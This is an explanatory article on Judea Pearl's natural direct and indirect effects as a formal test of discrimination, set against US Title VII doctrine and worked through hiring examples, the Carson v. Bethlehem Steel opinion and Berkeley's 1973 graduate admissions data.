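# Pearl's direct and indirect effects as a definition of discrimination, and where US law differs

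## Causal models and the two kinds of discrimination claim

Discrimination in US employment law is partly a question of cause and effect. When a rejected applicant sues an employer for sex discrimination, the court asks whether the applicant's sex made a difference to the decision. A gap between the hiring rates of men and women does not prove that it did, because the men and women who applied may also have differed in training or experience.

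In 2001 Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed a formula for the natural direct effect, which is roughly the change in an outcome when one attribute changes and everything else stays as it was. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* presents this formula as a literal translation of a court's test for discrimination. A second formula, for the natural indirect effect, measures the attribute's influence on the outcome through an intermediate factor, such as an applicant's qualifications. Both formulas presuppose a causal model.

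### A model of a hiring decision

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, showing how the variable's value follows from its direct causes and from unobserved background factors. Pearl's hiring example needs three variables. X is the applicant's sex, Z is the applicant's qualifications and Y is the decision to hire. Sex here is the protected attribute, a characteristic on which the law forbids employers to base certain decisions. The equations are:

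- x = f_X(u_X)
- z = f_Z(x, u_Z)
- y = f_Y(x, z, u_Y)

In the last line, the decision depends on the applicant's sex and qualifications and on u_Y, which stands for everything else that influences the employer, such as a referee's letter or the interviewer's mood. The functions can take any form. If an employer ignores sex, x makes no difference in f_Y.

Equations of this kind represent causation in one direction only. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, gives the example of an equation that sets the severity of a symptom equal to the severity of the disease times a constant, plus other factors. Algebra allows the equation to be rearranged to express the disease in terms of the symptom, but suppressing the symptom does not cure the disease. To show the direction, analysts draw a graph beside the equations, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The hiring graph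 has three arrows: X → Z, Z → Y and X → Y. Sex can therefore affect hiring directly or through qualifications.

The analyst makes most of the assumptions by leaving arrows out. Drawing an arrow allows for an influence that the data may later show to be zero, whereas omitting one assumes there is no influence. The hiring graph also has no link between the background terms u_Z and u_Y, which amounts to assuming that nothing unrecorded affects both qualifications and hiring. For real applicants, this assumption is strong and often false.

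### Observing a value and setting it

An analyst observes X by looking up the people whose X has a certain value and noting how they fared, which gives an ordinary conditional probability, P(Y | X = x). To set X instead, the analyst replaces the equation for X with the chosen value, leaves every other equation alone and works out what follows for the whole population. Pearl writes the result as P(Y | do(X = x)).

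The two can differ greatly. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) uses the example of a hypothetical automated system that decides which teachers to fire at the end of the year, and considers whether it penalises teachers whose classes started low. Half of the schools are in high-income neighbourhoods, where 80% of classes start high, and half are in low-income neighbourhoods, where 20% do. In the high-income schools, the system fires 25% of the teachers whose classes started low and 6.75% of the rest. In the low-income schools, it fires 1% of the teachers whose classes started low and 2% of the rest.

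The observed firing rates are the same for teachers with low-starting and high-starting classes. Teachers with low-starting classes work mostly in low-income schools, where the system seldom fires anyone, so their overall rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 25% = 5.8%. The rate for teachers with high-starting classes is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 6.75%, which is also 5.8%. But if we set the starting level so that every teacher in both kinds of school had a low-starting class, the system would fire 13% of them (half of 1% plus half of 25%). If we set every class to start high, it would fire 4.4%, a difference of 8.6 percentage points.

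More records of the same sort would not have helped. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* proves that observational data alone almost never determine what would happen if someone set a variable to a particular value. The analyst also has to assume which variables cause which. Here the assumption was that a school's location affects both the level of its classes and the firing decision.

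Because the plaintiff is one person, a lawsuit usually requires something more specific than a population rate. Pearl writes Y_x(u) for the value Y would take for a person with background factors u, had X been x. To compute it, we keep u fixed, replace the equation for X with the value x, and solve the remaining equations again.

For example, suppose an employer gives applicants one point for each year of experience, up to ten points for the interview and two points for being a man, and hires anyone with at least ten points. Suppose also that a man would have three more years of experience than a woman with the same background factors, because women in this trade more often interrupt their careers. Anna has four years of experience and scores five in the interview, for a total of nine points, so Y_female(u) is a rejection. If she had been a man, she would have had seven years of experience,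 five points for the interview and the two-point bonus, for a total of fourteen, so Y_male(u) is a job.

Beth has the same four years but scores only three at interview, for a total of seven. As a man, she too would have gotten the job, with twelve points, so sex made a difference to both women. But if we change their sex and leave experience at four years, Anna has eleven points and gets the job, while Beth has nine and does not. The bonus for men is enough to explain Anna's rejection, but Beth's depends on the missing years of experience.

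Real employers rarely leave such a clear record of how they score applicants. As Makhlouf and colleagues point out, when an employer turns down a woman, we observe her outcome as a woman but cannot observe the outcome she would have had as a man. Statisticians in the potential-outcomes tradition start from such pairs of outcomes, whereas Pearl derives them from the equations. *Causal Inference* (2025), a review of the field, treats structural models and potential outcomes as separate frameworks alongside causal graphs. The choice between structural models and potential outcomes matters little for legal purposes, because under either framework the unobserved outcome has to be inferred from a model or from other people's outcomes.

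### When to hold a variable fixed

Expert witnesses in discrimination cases spend much of their time on "controls", the variables they hold fixed when they compare groups. Whether a control helps depends on the variable's position in the causal graph.

In the firing example, school location is a confounder, which means that it affects two other variables and so makes them correlate without either causing the other. To hold it fixed, the analyst compares teachers within each kind of neighbourhood, then averages the results, weighted by how common each kind is. This method produced the figures of 13% and 4.4%. Pearl's back-door criterion generalises the method. To estimate the effect of X, the analyst should control for variables that block every path leading into X by an arrow, but not for anything that X affects.

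Qualifications break the last part of that rule in the hiring graph because they are a mediator, a variable that the attribute affects and that in turn affects the decision. Comparing men and women with equal qualifications removes whatever part of the effect runs through qualifications. The comparison therefore understates the total effect of being a woman on an applicant's chances if the direct effect and the effect through qualifications work in the same direction. Someone who wants to know whether the employer treats equally qualified men and women differently wants to remove that part, and needs some way of holding the mediator fixed.

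Even then there is a problem, because a mediator can also be a collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it. Learning about a common effect can link causes that are otherwise independent. For example, two fair coins land independently, but if a truthful witness reports that at least one shows tails, then seeing heads on one guarantees tails on the other.

Pearl finds the same pattern in hiring. Suppose that persistence, which no one has recorded, helps people both earn a degree and do well at interview. To use made-up numbers, suppose half of the men and half of the women are persistent, and the employer hires every persistent applicant and nobody else. All the men earn the degree, but only the persistent women do, because women face more obstacles on the way. Among degree holders, the employer therefore hires every woman and only half of the men. An analyst who compares men and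 women with the same qualification would report a 50-point advantage for women, even though the employer ignores sex. With different numbers, the same error could hide real bias against women.

If we had set the degree by awarding it to everyone, the employer would have hired half of each group and there would have been no gap. This is why Pearl insists that a direct effect requires setting the mediator, and that selecting people who share a value is not a substitute. Analysts cannot hand out degrees, so they try to measure persistence and control for that as well, which works only if they know what to measure.

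Correlations alone do not show whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator. C is a confounder if it causes both X and Y, and a mediator if X causes C and C causes Y. Both arrangements can produce the same correlations, and a larger sample does not help tell them apart. Two statisticians with identical records can therefore disagree about whether an employer discriminates solely because they assume different causal graphs.

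### Title VII and its two claims

The main federal law on discrimination at work is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. As codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, it bars employers from refusing to hire, discharging or otherwise discriminating against any individual "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". The words "because of" are causal, and the next clause uses them again to bar employers from segregating or classifying workers on the same grounds. The Act does not define them in terms of any causal model.

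Two kinds of discrimination claim have developed under Title VII. A disparate treatment claim alleges that an employer treated someone worse because of a protected attribute, which lawyers usually call intentional discrimination. A disparate impact claim alleges that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. *Facts about Race/Color Discrimination*, from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, covers both. It describes a neutral policy as unlawful if it disproportionately excludes minorities and is not job related.

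Anna's complaint is a plain case of disparate treatment, since the employer added two points for men. Beth would have the same complaint about the bonus, but removing it would not have got her the job. She would do better to challenge the rule of one point per year of experience, which applies to everyone but leaves women three points behind men on average. If that rule produced a large enough gap between men and women, she could bring a disparate-impact claim, and the employer would have to defend the rule as job related and consistent with business necessity.

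Courts use more than one standard of causation for disparate treatment. The but-for standard requires the plaintiff to show that the employer would have decided differently if the protected attribute had been different. Under the motivating-factor standard, which Congress added to Title VII in 1991, the plaintiff only has to show that the attribute was one of the reasons for the decision.

Disparate impact also involves causation, but the cause is the employer's rule and the effect is a gap between groups. The U.S. Code requires the complaining party to show that "a particular employment practice" causes the disparity. In the hiring graph, the plaintiff challenges part of f_Y, the way the employer turns qualifications into decisions, and does not have to show a direct arrow from X to Y.

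The statute also bars employers from responding to such a gap by adjusting employment test scores, or using different pass marks, according to race or sex. An employer therefore cannot offset an indirect effect of race or sex by adding a bonus that depends directly on either.

Disparate impact is the less legally secure of the two claims. According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), it began with the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in Griggs v. Duke Power Co., and Congress added it to the statute in 1991. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to give its enforcement low priority. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they pressed employers to discriminate by race. The EEOC has since sent a proposal to withdraw its decades-old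 guidelines to the White House for review, as reported in Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII and that private plaintiffs can still sue, as can those who rely on state law.

Pearl's direct effect would include the two-point bonus for men but not the three points that women lose for experience, which Beth needs for her claim. It therefore seems to fit disparate treatment well and disparate impact not at all, but an invented scoring sheet is an easy test. Real employers and universities influence the qualifications they later judge, and they act on mixed motives, so it is unclear whether the direct effect alone identifies what the law forbids.

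## Carson v. Bethlehem Steel: how a court's sentence became the natural direct effect

Cathy Carson was a clerk in the print shop of Bethlehem Steel's engineering department. The company fired her before her probationary period ended, and she sued under Title VII, alleging that it fired her because she was white. The supervisor who fired her was white, and so was her replacement. Judge James Moody ruled for the company without a trial. Carson appealed to the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and lost again.

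Pearl took the legal test for discrimination from one sentence in *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996), a short, unsigned opinion by three Seventh Circuit judges.

### The question in Carson's appeal

A plaintiff in a discrimination case must first make a prima facie case, which means producing enough evidence to require an answer from the employer. The judges had to decide what she must show to do this. Moody had remarked that Carson could not make a prima facie case because her replacement was of her own race. The Supreme Court had just rejected that reasoning in an age-discrimination case, O'Connor v. Consolidated Coin Caterers, and the Seventh Circuit applied the same principle to race.

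The judges explained why with an imaginary employer who ranks all staff once a year, keeps white workers in the top half, and keeps Black workers only if they are in the top quarter. A Black worker at the 60th percentile loses her job, while white workers with the same rank keep theirs. That is race discrimination, and hiring another Black worker afterwards does not undo it, because the law protects individuals, not groups.

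The judges then stated a test for every employment-discrimination case. The court must ask whether the employer "would have taken the same action" if the employee had been of a different race, age, sex, religion or national origin "and everything else had remained the same".

Pearl's quotation, which comes through a 1997 article by J. L. Gastwirth on statistical evidence, ends slightly differently, with "had been the same". The court's original wording fits the formula better because "remained" implies that the employee's other characteristics stay as they are. "Had been the same" could also mean that they are set to one level for everybody, which would give a different formula.

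The judges' correction did not help Carson. Bethlehem said it fired her because she was a mediocre employee who could not get along with her colleagues. She agreed that someone had to go, but thought a Black co-worker was more to blame. The judges replied that their job was to decide whether the real reason was race, not whether the company had made a good decision, and they found no evidence that justified a trial.

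### From the sentence to a formula

In the hiring model, the function f_Z gives an applicant's qualifications and f_Y gives the employer's decision. Let Z_male(u) be the qualifications that a person with background factors u would have as a man, and Z_female(u) the qualifications the same person would have as a woman. To calculate a natural direct effect for one person, we start with the decision about that person as a man, change "male" to "female" in f_Y only, and subtract the old decision from the new one:

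NDE(u) = f_Y(female, Z_male(u), u_Y) − f_Y(male, Z_male(u), u_Y)

If a job offer counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, the result is −1 for someone who would lose the job by being treated as a woman, and 0 for someone who would get the same decision either way. Pearl calls the criterion "doubly-hypothetical" because it combines the decision a person would get as a woman with the qualifications they would have as a man, and nobody is ever in both positions.

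The judges' illustration has the same form, with the Black employee's actual situation as the baseline. If her race changes from Black to white in the retention rule while her rank stays at the 60th percentile, she keeps her job, so the effect is +1.

The choice of baseline can change the natural direct effect. Pearl makes "male" the baseline, but to answer the court's question about a rejected woman, we start from her as she is. Anna, in the earlier scoring example, missed the job by one point. With Pearl's baseline, we start from the man she would have been, who has fourteen points. Without the two-point bonus for men, he has twelve and is still hired, so the natural direct effect is zero. With "female" as the baseline, Anna keeps her own experience, gains two points and gets the job, so the effect is +1.

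Pearl's broader definition covers Anna, because sex has a natural direct effect on a decision under that definition if changing a person's sex in either direction makes a difference. But to answer the court's question with a number, the analyst should use the plaintiff's actual sex as the baseline.

For a whole population, we average over everyone's background factors. Writing E for that average and leaving out the (u) to save space, the four effects of changing from male to female are:

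- Total effect: TE = E[f_Y(female, Z_female, u_Y) − f_Y(male, Z_male, u_Y)]
- Controlled direct effect: CDE(z) = E[f_Y(female, z, u_Y) − f_Y(male, z, u_Y)]
- Natural direct effect: NDE = E[f_Y(female, Z_male, u_Y) − f_Y(male, Z_male, u_Y)]
- Natural indirect effect: NIE = E[f_Y(male, Z_female, u_Y) − f_Y(male, Z_male, u_Y)]

For the controlled direct effect, the analyst picks one level of qualifications, z, and gives it to everyone. For the natural direct effect, each person keeps the level he or she would have had at the baseline.

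Pearl illustrates the difference with a patient who takes aspirin only when receiving a certain drug, which works only in combination with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient, because that effect is measured with aspirin held at the level the patient would take without the drug, which is none. The controlled direct effect with aspirin set to a normal dose is positive. The same can happen in hiring if an employer rejects everyone without a licence and prefers men among those who have one. For a woman without a licence, the natural direct effect of changing her sex is zero, although the employer would have discriminated against her if she had held one.

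The natural indirect effect reverses what changes and what stays fixed, so the employer treats everyone as a man, but each person's qualifications change to what they would have been as a woman. It has no controlled version, because holding a variable fixed cannot switch off the direct arrow from sex to hiring. For this reason, Pearl thought before 2001 that indirect effects had no operational meaning. The solution was to switch off the arrow by using the old value of sex in the equation for hiring and the new value in the equation for qualifications. The same method can define path-specific effects, which are the effects carried along chosen causal paths in a larger graph.

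### Why the parts do not add up

Suppose 60% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants are qualified. The employer hires 80% of qualified men, 50% of qualified women, and 20% of unqualified applicants of either sex. Suppose also that sex causes the difference in qualifications and that there is no confounding.

Men's overall hiring rate is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56%, and women's is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 20% = 32%. The same arithmetic gives the rates for two hypothetical groups, one with men's qualifications treated as women and one with women's qualifications treated as men:

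| | Men's qualifications | Women's qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| Treated as men | 56% | 44% |
| Treated as women | 38% | 32% |

The total effect of being female is 32 − 56 = −24 points. The natural direct effect is 38 − 56 = −18 points, and the natural indirect effect is 44 − 56 = −12 points. The controlled direct effect is −30 points for the qualified and 0 for the unqualified.

The direct and indirect effects sum to −30, while the total effect is −24. Suppose that of 100 applicants, 40 would be qualified whether they were men or women, 20 would be qualified only as men, and 40 would be unqualified either way. The difference comes from the 20 who would be qualified only as men. Being treated as women while staying qualified would cut their hiring rate from 80% to 50%, and losing the qualification while still being treated as men would cut it from 80% to 20%. Both changes together would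 also cut it to 20%, because unqualified women are hired at the same rate as unqualified men. Adding the two effects therefore counts 30 points of the loss twice for a fifth of the applicants, or 6 points overall.

Pearl gives an identity that always holds:

TE(male → female) = NDE(male → female) − NIE(female → male)

To derive it, we go from men's actual rate to women's in two steps. Treating men as women lowers the rate from 56% to 38%, a natural direct effect of −18 points. Replacing men's qualifications with women's, while still treating everyone as a woman, lowers it from 38% to 32%. This 6-point drop is the natural indirect effect of changing from female to male, +6, with its sign reversed. The total effect is therefore −18 − 6 = −24 points. When effects are linear, so that the size of the bias is the same at every level of qualifications, reversing the direction of the change only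 reverses the effect's sign, and the total is the familiar sum of the direct and indirect effects.

Expert witnesses could exploit this. A plaintiff's expert could say that direct bias accounts for 18 of the 24 points, or three-quarters of the gap, and the employer's expert could reply that qualifications account for 12, or half. Both figures follow correctly from Pearl's definitions. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, describes two ways to measure how much a mediator, here qualifications, contributes. The gap would shrink by 6 points if sex could not affect qualifications, so 6 points depend on the mediator. If sex acted only through qualifications, the gap would be 12 points, so the mediator is sufficient to explain 12.

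Neither expert's figure is the right one for a court working out how many women lost jobs because of bias. That calculation starts from the women's actual qualifications, so the baseline is female. Treating them as men would raise their hiring rate from 32% to 44%, or 120 more jobs per 1,000 female applicants, provided there were enough vacancies. An expert who used the natural direct effect of −18 percentage points would claim 180, because that effect weights the penalty for qualified women by men's larger share of qualified applicants.

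### Pearl's policy readings

Pearl describes the natural direct effect as the change in men's hiring if employers were told to treat men's applications as though they were women's. The natural indirect effect is the change in men's hiring if men were trained to have the same distribution of qualifications as women. Neither policy is realistic, but they illustrate how each effect is defined by disabling one route by which sex affects hiring and leaving the others working. A controlled effect instead describes what happens when someone sets a variable to a chosen value.

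Pearl also suggests a more realistic use for the natural indirect effect. If lawmakers forbade employers to ask applicants their sex, and employers had no other way of finding out, any remaining difference between the hiring rates of men and women would have to come through qualifications. The natural indirect effect, calculated from earlier data, would predict the size of that difference, which is 12 points in the example.

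That prediction uses the natural indirect effect, which assumes that an employer who cannot see applicants' sex will treat everyone as it used to treat men. If the employer instead treated everyone as it used to treat women, men's rate would be 38% and women's 32%, a gap of only 6 points.

The result also depends on the number of vacancies. With 100 applicants of each sex, the employer originally hired 56 men and 32 women, 88 people in all. Treating every applicant as a man would require 100 jobs. If only 88 jobs are available, and the employer still hires 20% of the unqualified applicants, it can hire 68% of the qualified ones. The hiring rate would then be 48.8% for men and 39.2% for women, a gap of 9.6 points.

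In the 2014 article, Pearl compares two reforms that a policymaker might fund: making hiring decisions gender-blind, which he links to the direct effect, and removing inequality in education or job qualifications, which he links to the indirect effect. Each reform does act through the path he names, but the size of its effect again depends on the baseline. If the employer treated women as men, their hiring rate would rise by 12 points, from 32% to 44%. If women had men's qualifications but the employer's bias continued, the rate would rise by 6 points, to 38%. The remaining 6 points of the gap would close only if both reforms succeeded, because a biased employer rewards a qualification less in women than in men. A policymaker who took the figures of −18 and −12 as the gains available to women would overestimate both reforms.

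### Estimating the effects from data

So far, the hiring rates have come from an example in which we know the causes. An analyst in a real case has records of each applicant's sex and qualifications and of the employer's decision. If nothing unrecorded affects more than one of these, the records are enough. Pearl's formulas for this simple case are:

- NDE = Σ_z [E(Y | female, z) − E(Y | male, z)] × P(z | male)
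- NIE = Σ_z E(Y | male, z) × [P(z | female) − P(z | male)]

To find the natural direct effect, the analyst subtracts men's hiring rate from women's at each level of qualifications, then averages the differences, weighting each by the share of men who are at that level. In the example, this is −30 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.4 = −18. To find the natural indirect effect, the analyst keeps men's hiring rates but replaces men's share at each level with women's, which changes the overall hiring rate by 80 × (0.4 − 0.6) + 20 × (0.6 − 0.4) = −12.

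Real applicants usually differ in other ways that affect both their qualifications and their chances of being hired. Pearl (2014) therefore gives a more general set of conditions. The analyst needs recorded background variables, W, for which all of the following hold:

1. Sex does not affect any variable in W.
2. Among people with the same W, and with sex held constant, nothing else confounds the relationship between qualifications and hiring.
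3. The data allow the analyst to work out the effect of sex on qualifications among people with the same W.
4. The data also allow the analyst to work out the joint effect of sex and qualifications on hiring among people with the same W.

If these conditions hold, the analyst calculates the effect within each group that shares the same W and averages the results, weighted by group size. The conditions are less strict than those in much of the earlier literature. For example, the analyst may use additional variables to satisfy the third and fourth conditions, and can use different ones for each.

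An analyst who measured persistence, the hidden trait in the earlier degree example, could include it in W. But if being brought up as a girl makes people more or less persistent, sex affects persistence, which violates the first condition. These conditions then no longer justify the estimate, even if the analyst measured persistence perfectly.

The second condition is also stronger than it looks. In Pearl's 2001 notation, it requires that, among people with the same W, the decision someone would receive as a woman with qualifications z be independent of the qualifications the same person would have had as a man. This links two hypothetical worlds, because no one can be observed both as a woman being considered for a job and as a man acquiring qualifications.

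The 100 applicants show why ordinary experiments cannot test this assumption. The figure of 38% for men treated as women depends on how many of the 20 people who would be qualified only as men would be hired if they were qualified women. The simple formula assumes that half would be, the same as for everyone else. That gives 20 hires from the 40 who are always qualified, 10 from these 20 and 8 from the 40 who are never qualified.

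But suppose the employer would hire 16 of these 20 as qualified women, and 14 of the 40 who are never qualified if they became qualified. The hiring rate for men treated as women would then be 20 + 16 + 8 = 44%, and the natural direct effect would be −12 percentage points. If the employer would instead hire only 4 of the 20 and 26 of the 40, the rate would be 32% and the effect −24 percentage points.

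An experimenter who could assign sex and qualifications would see the same results in all three cases. If everyone were a woman with the qualification, the employer would hire 50 of the 100. Those 50 would include 30 of the 60 people who would not have earned the qualification as women. The cases differ only in how those 30 are divided between people who would have earned the qualification as men and people who would not, and we cannot tell which women belong to which group.

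James Robins and Sander Greenland pointed out this difficulty in 1992. Researchers could overcome it by experiment only if they tested the same people under both conditions, as if the first test had never happened. According to Pearl, researchers then neglected natural effects for nine years because these effects seemed to have no empirical content. The 2001 paper revived them by showing which assumptions are enough to estimate them. Pearl accepts that the assumptions are untestable, but argues that they differ little from the no-confounding assumptions that researchers routinely make.

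The controlled direct effect does not have this problem, because it requires no information about what qualifications anyone would have had. Pearl's instruction to treat men's applications as women's also suggests a way to avoid the problem. An experimenter could take real men's applications, change only the stated sex and send them to employers. The men's qualifications would stay the same, so the responses would show the 38% directly. However, the experiment would measure how employers respond to the sex stated on an application, which may not be everything a court means by an employee's sex.

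### What the sentence is worth in law

The sentence has little value as precedent. Seventh Circuit decisions do not bind the other courts of appeals or the Supreme Court, and the outcome of this case did not depend on the sentence. The judges used it to explain why a replacement's race is not decisive, then ruled against Carson because she had no good evidence that race was the real reason for her dismissal.

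The court's sentence is also too broad. The judges wrote of "any employment-discrimination case", but an employer can be liable for disparate impact even if it would have treated the same employee the same way had she been of another race. The opinion cites one such case, Connecticut v. Teal, a few lines earlier. The sentence does not fit the motivating-factor standard either, because a plaintiff can win under that standard even if the employer would have made the same decision anyway. The natural direct effect therefore translates a court's summary of only one kind of claim.

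An average effect may not apply to a plaintiff who brings that kind of claim alone. If an employer penalised women in one department and favoured them in another, the average natural direct effect could be zero, but a woman rejected by the first department would still have a good claim. She needs to show the effect in her own case. No one can observe that effect, so the relevant number is closer to the probability of necessity, which is the probability that she would not have been rejected if she had been a man.

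### Who has to prove it

Pearl mistakenly writes that "defendants must prove" that sex and race do not directly influence hiring. Under US law, the plaintiff in an ordinary disparate-treatment case has to persuade the court that the employer discriminated.

The confusion is understandable, because employers do have to respond. When a plaintiff has no direct evidence, such as a manager's admission, courts usually follow the steps that the Supreme Court laid down in McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green in 1973. The Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026) sets them out:

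1. The plaintiff makes a prima facie case by showing that she has a protected trait, that she was qualified, that the employer took action against her, and that someone without the trait received better treatment.
2. The employer gives a legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason for its action.
3. The plaintiff tries to show that this reason is a pretext.

At the second step, the employer only has to produce evidence of a reason, without having to convince anyone that the reason is true. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in 1993 that deciding whether the employer has met this burden "can involve no credibility assessment".

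A court may infer discrimination from an employer's false explanation, but it does not have to. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the trial judge did not believe a halfway house's reasons for dismissing a Black supervisor, but still ruled for the employer because the supervisor had not proved that the hostility towards him was racial rather than personal. An appeals court held that he was entitled to win because he had discredited all the employer's reasons, but the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed.

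In the hiring model, proof of pretext shows that the employer misdescribed f_Y, but not that race is one of its inputs. The dismissal could instead have resulted from personal dislike, which belongs in u_Y with the other unrecorded influences.

The natural direct effect rests on assumptions that cannot be tested, so the outcome of a case can depend on who has to defend them. Suppose an employer's records are consistent with a natural direct effect anywhere between −10 and +2 points, depending on what one assumes about unrecorded traits. If employers had to disprove a direct effect, as Pearl supposes, this employer would lose. Under the actual rule, a plaintiff with no other evidence would lose, because she could not show that the effect more likely than not existed.

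### Ames and the challenges to McDonnell Douglas

Carson, who was white, said that her employer had favoured a Black colleague. Nearly thirty years later, the Supreme Court considered whether plaintiffs from majority groups need extra evidence at the first step. The plaintiff, Marlean Ames, was a heterosexual woman who worked as an administrator for the Ohio Department of Youth Services. She applied for a management post, but her supervisors gave it to a lesbian woman. They then demoted Ames and gave her old job to a gay man.

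The lower courts rejected her claim because she had not shown "background circumstances" suggesting that hers was the unusual employer that discriminates against the majority. The appeals court explained that she could have shown them with statistics or with evidence that a member of the minority group had made the decisions. Four other circuits had similar rules.

In June 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this requirement. As the Congressional Research Service recounts, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that Title VII gives every individual the same protection, whether or not that person belongs to a minority. The Court also repeated that the requirements of a prima facie case were never meant to be rigid. The Seventh Circuit had similarly said in Carson's case that a plaintiff could establish a prima facie case with any evidence strong enough to win if the employer offered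 no response.

Pearl's definition is consistent with the ruling because it is the same for both groups, and we can calculate a natural direct effect with either one as the baseline. The "background circumstances" rule dealt with how much evidence a court needs before it will believe that the effect exists, a question the formula doesn't cover.

The Court did not decide in Ames whether to keep the McDonnell Douglas steps. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, wrote separately to criticise them. Thomas argued that the steps have no basis in the text of Title VII and do not account for employers with both lawful and unlawful motives. He also said that judges designed them for weighing evidence at trial but now use them mainly to decide whether a case goes to trial. He reminded lower courts that the Supreme Court has never required them to use the steps for that decision.

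Opponents of the framework responded with a series of petitions, which the Court turned down. On January 12, 2026, it declined to hear the case of Julio Licinio, a former medical school dean. Employment Law Worldview's *Rethinking Summary Judgment in Employment Discrimination Litigation* (2026) reports that he called the framework a judicial invention that denies employees their day in court, and that no justice dissented.

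In May, the Court declined to review the framework's "continued viability" (Mealey's, *High Court Rejects Cases On Union Authority, McDonnell Douglas, DEI Bias, More*, 2026). The same month, it refused to hear two former workers at an Arkansas steel plant who said that an appeals court had misapplied the framework (Mealey's, *High Court Won't Review Workers' Challenge To Racial Bias Claims Dismissal*, 2026). In October, it declined to hear a Black career counsellor's case, which offered another chance to revisit the 1973 ruling (Law360, *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit*).

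When the justices refuse to hear a case, they are not endorsing the lower court's decision, so they may still take up the question. For now, lower courts can keep using the McDonnell Douglas steps. If the Court abandoned them, plaintiffs would still have to prove that the employer acted because of a protected attribute, but they could present all their evidence together instead of fitting it into three stages.

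## Berkeley graduate admissions in 1973: department choice as a mediator

The University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied for graduate study for the autumn of 1973. Eugene Hammel, an associate dean, noticed the gap. According to *The Book of Why* (Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, 2018), he decided to investigate before anyone else started asking questions, and enlisted the statistician Peter Bickel. Their article with J. W. O'Connell, who worked in the university's data processing office, became a standard example in the study of discrimination.

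Berkeley's admissions records are a good test of Pearl's formulas because they contain the three variables of his hiring graph, with department choice in place of qualifications. Sex may affect admission directly or through the department a person applies to, since some departments are much harder to enter than others. Nobody sued Berkeley over the figures, however, and Title VII covers employment rather than graduate admissions.

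### What the 1975 study found

Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell began *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975) with 12,763 complete applications to 101 departments, 8,442 from men and 4,321 from women. If sex and admission had been unrelated, Berkeley would have admitted about 277 more women than it did, a shortfall too large to be plausibly explained by chance.

At Berkeley, the faculty of each department largely decide whom to admit, so the three men looked for the departments responsible. They set aside 16 that had no female applicants or had turned nobody away. Of the other 85, only four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, and their combined shortfall was 26 women. Six departments had the opposite imbalance, with a shortfall of 64 men. (Pearl and Mackenzie's account, in which department after department favoured women, is too strong. Most showed no clear difference.)

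The shortfall in women's admissions came from the pattern of applications. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English but only 2% of those to mechanical engineering, and they generally applied to departments that were harder for both sexes to get into. The article explains the effect with two invented departments. Machismatics admits half of its applicants, 200 of 400 men and 100 of 200 women. Social warfare admits a third, 50 of 150 men and 150 of 450 women. Each department admits men and women at the same rate, but together they admit 45% of the men and 38% of the women. Statisticians call this kind of discrepancy Simpson's paradox.

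To allow for department choice, Bickel and colleagues multiplied the number of women applying to each department by that department's overall admission rate, then added up the results. They expected Berkeley to admit 1,433 women. It admitted 1,493, a small but statistically significant difference of 60 in women's favour. In the four previous years, the difference ranged from 4 fewer women than expected to 25 more, well within what chance would produce. They concluded that the campus as a whole had not discriminated against women.

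"Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions: Data from Berkeley" attributes women's lower overall admission rate to earlier schooling rather than to discrimination by admissions committees. Departments that required more mathematics tended to admit a larger proportion of their applicants (correlation 0.38). Students in the humanities and social sciences took longer to finish, which left fewer places for new students, and some applicants may have chosen those fields because they lacked the mathematics for others. In the article's words, women were "shunted by their socialization and education" towards crowded and poorly funded subjects.

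### The direct and indirect effects in six departments

*Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, an excerpt from Freedman, Pisani and Purves's statistics textbook (1998), gives figures for the six largest departments, which received over a third of all applications. Taken together, these departments show a wider gap between men's and women's admission rates than the campus as a whole. The numbers admitted below are the excerpt's admission rates multiplied by the number of applicants, rounded to whole people.

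| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Women's rate minus men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 512 of 825 (62%) | 89 of 108 (82%) | +20.3 |
| B | 353 of 560 (63%) | 17 of 25 (68%) | +5.0 |
| C | 120 of 325 (37%) | 202 of 593 (34%) | −2.9 |
| D | 138 of 417 (33%) | 131 of 375 (35%) | +1.8 |
| E | 53 of 191 (28%) | 94 of 393 (24%) | −3.8 |
| F | 22 of 373 (6%) | 24 of 341 (7%) | +1.1 |
| All six | 1,198 of 2,691 (44.5%) | 557 of 1,835 (30.4%) | −14.2 |

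Suppose for now that nothing unrecorded affects both department choice and admission. The total effect of changing from male to female is then the gap in the last row, −14.2 points.

As in the hiring example, the natural direct effect weights each difference by men's share of applications. Going from A to F, and using unrounded figures throughout, the sum is:

NDE = 6.2 + 1.0 − 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.2 = +7.1

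The natural indirect effect uses men's admission rates throughout. In department A, for example, that rate is 62.1%, and the share of applications falls from 30.7% for men to 5.9% for women, which contributes −15.4 points. The full sum is:

NIE = −15.4 − 12.3 + 7.5 + 1.6 + 4.0 + 0.3 = −14.3

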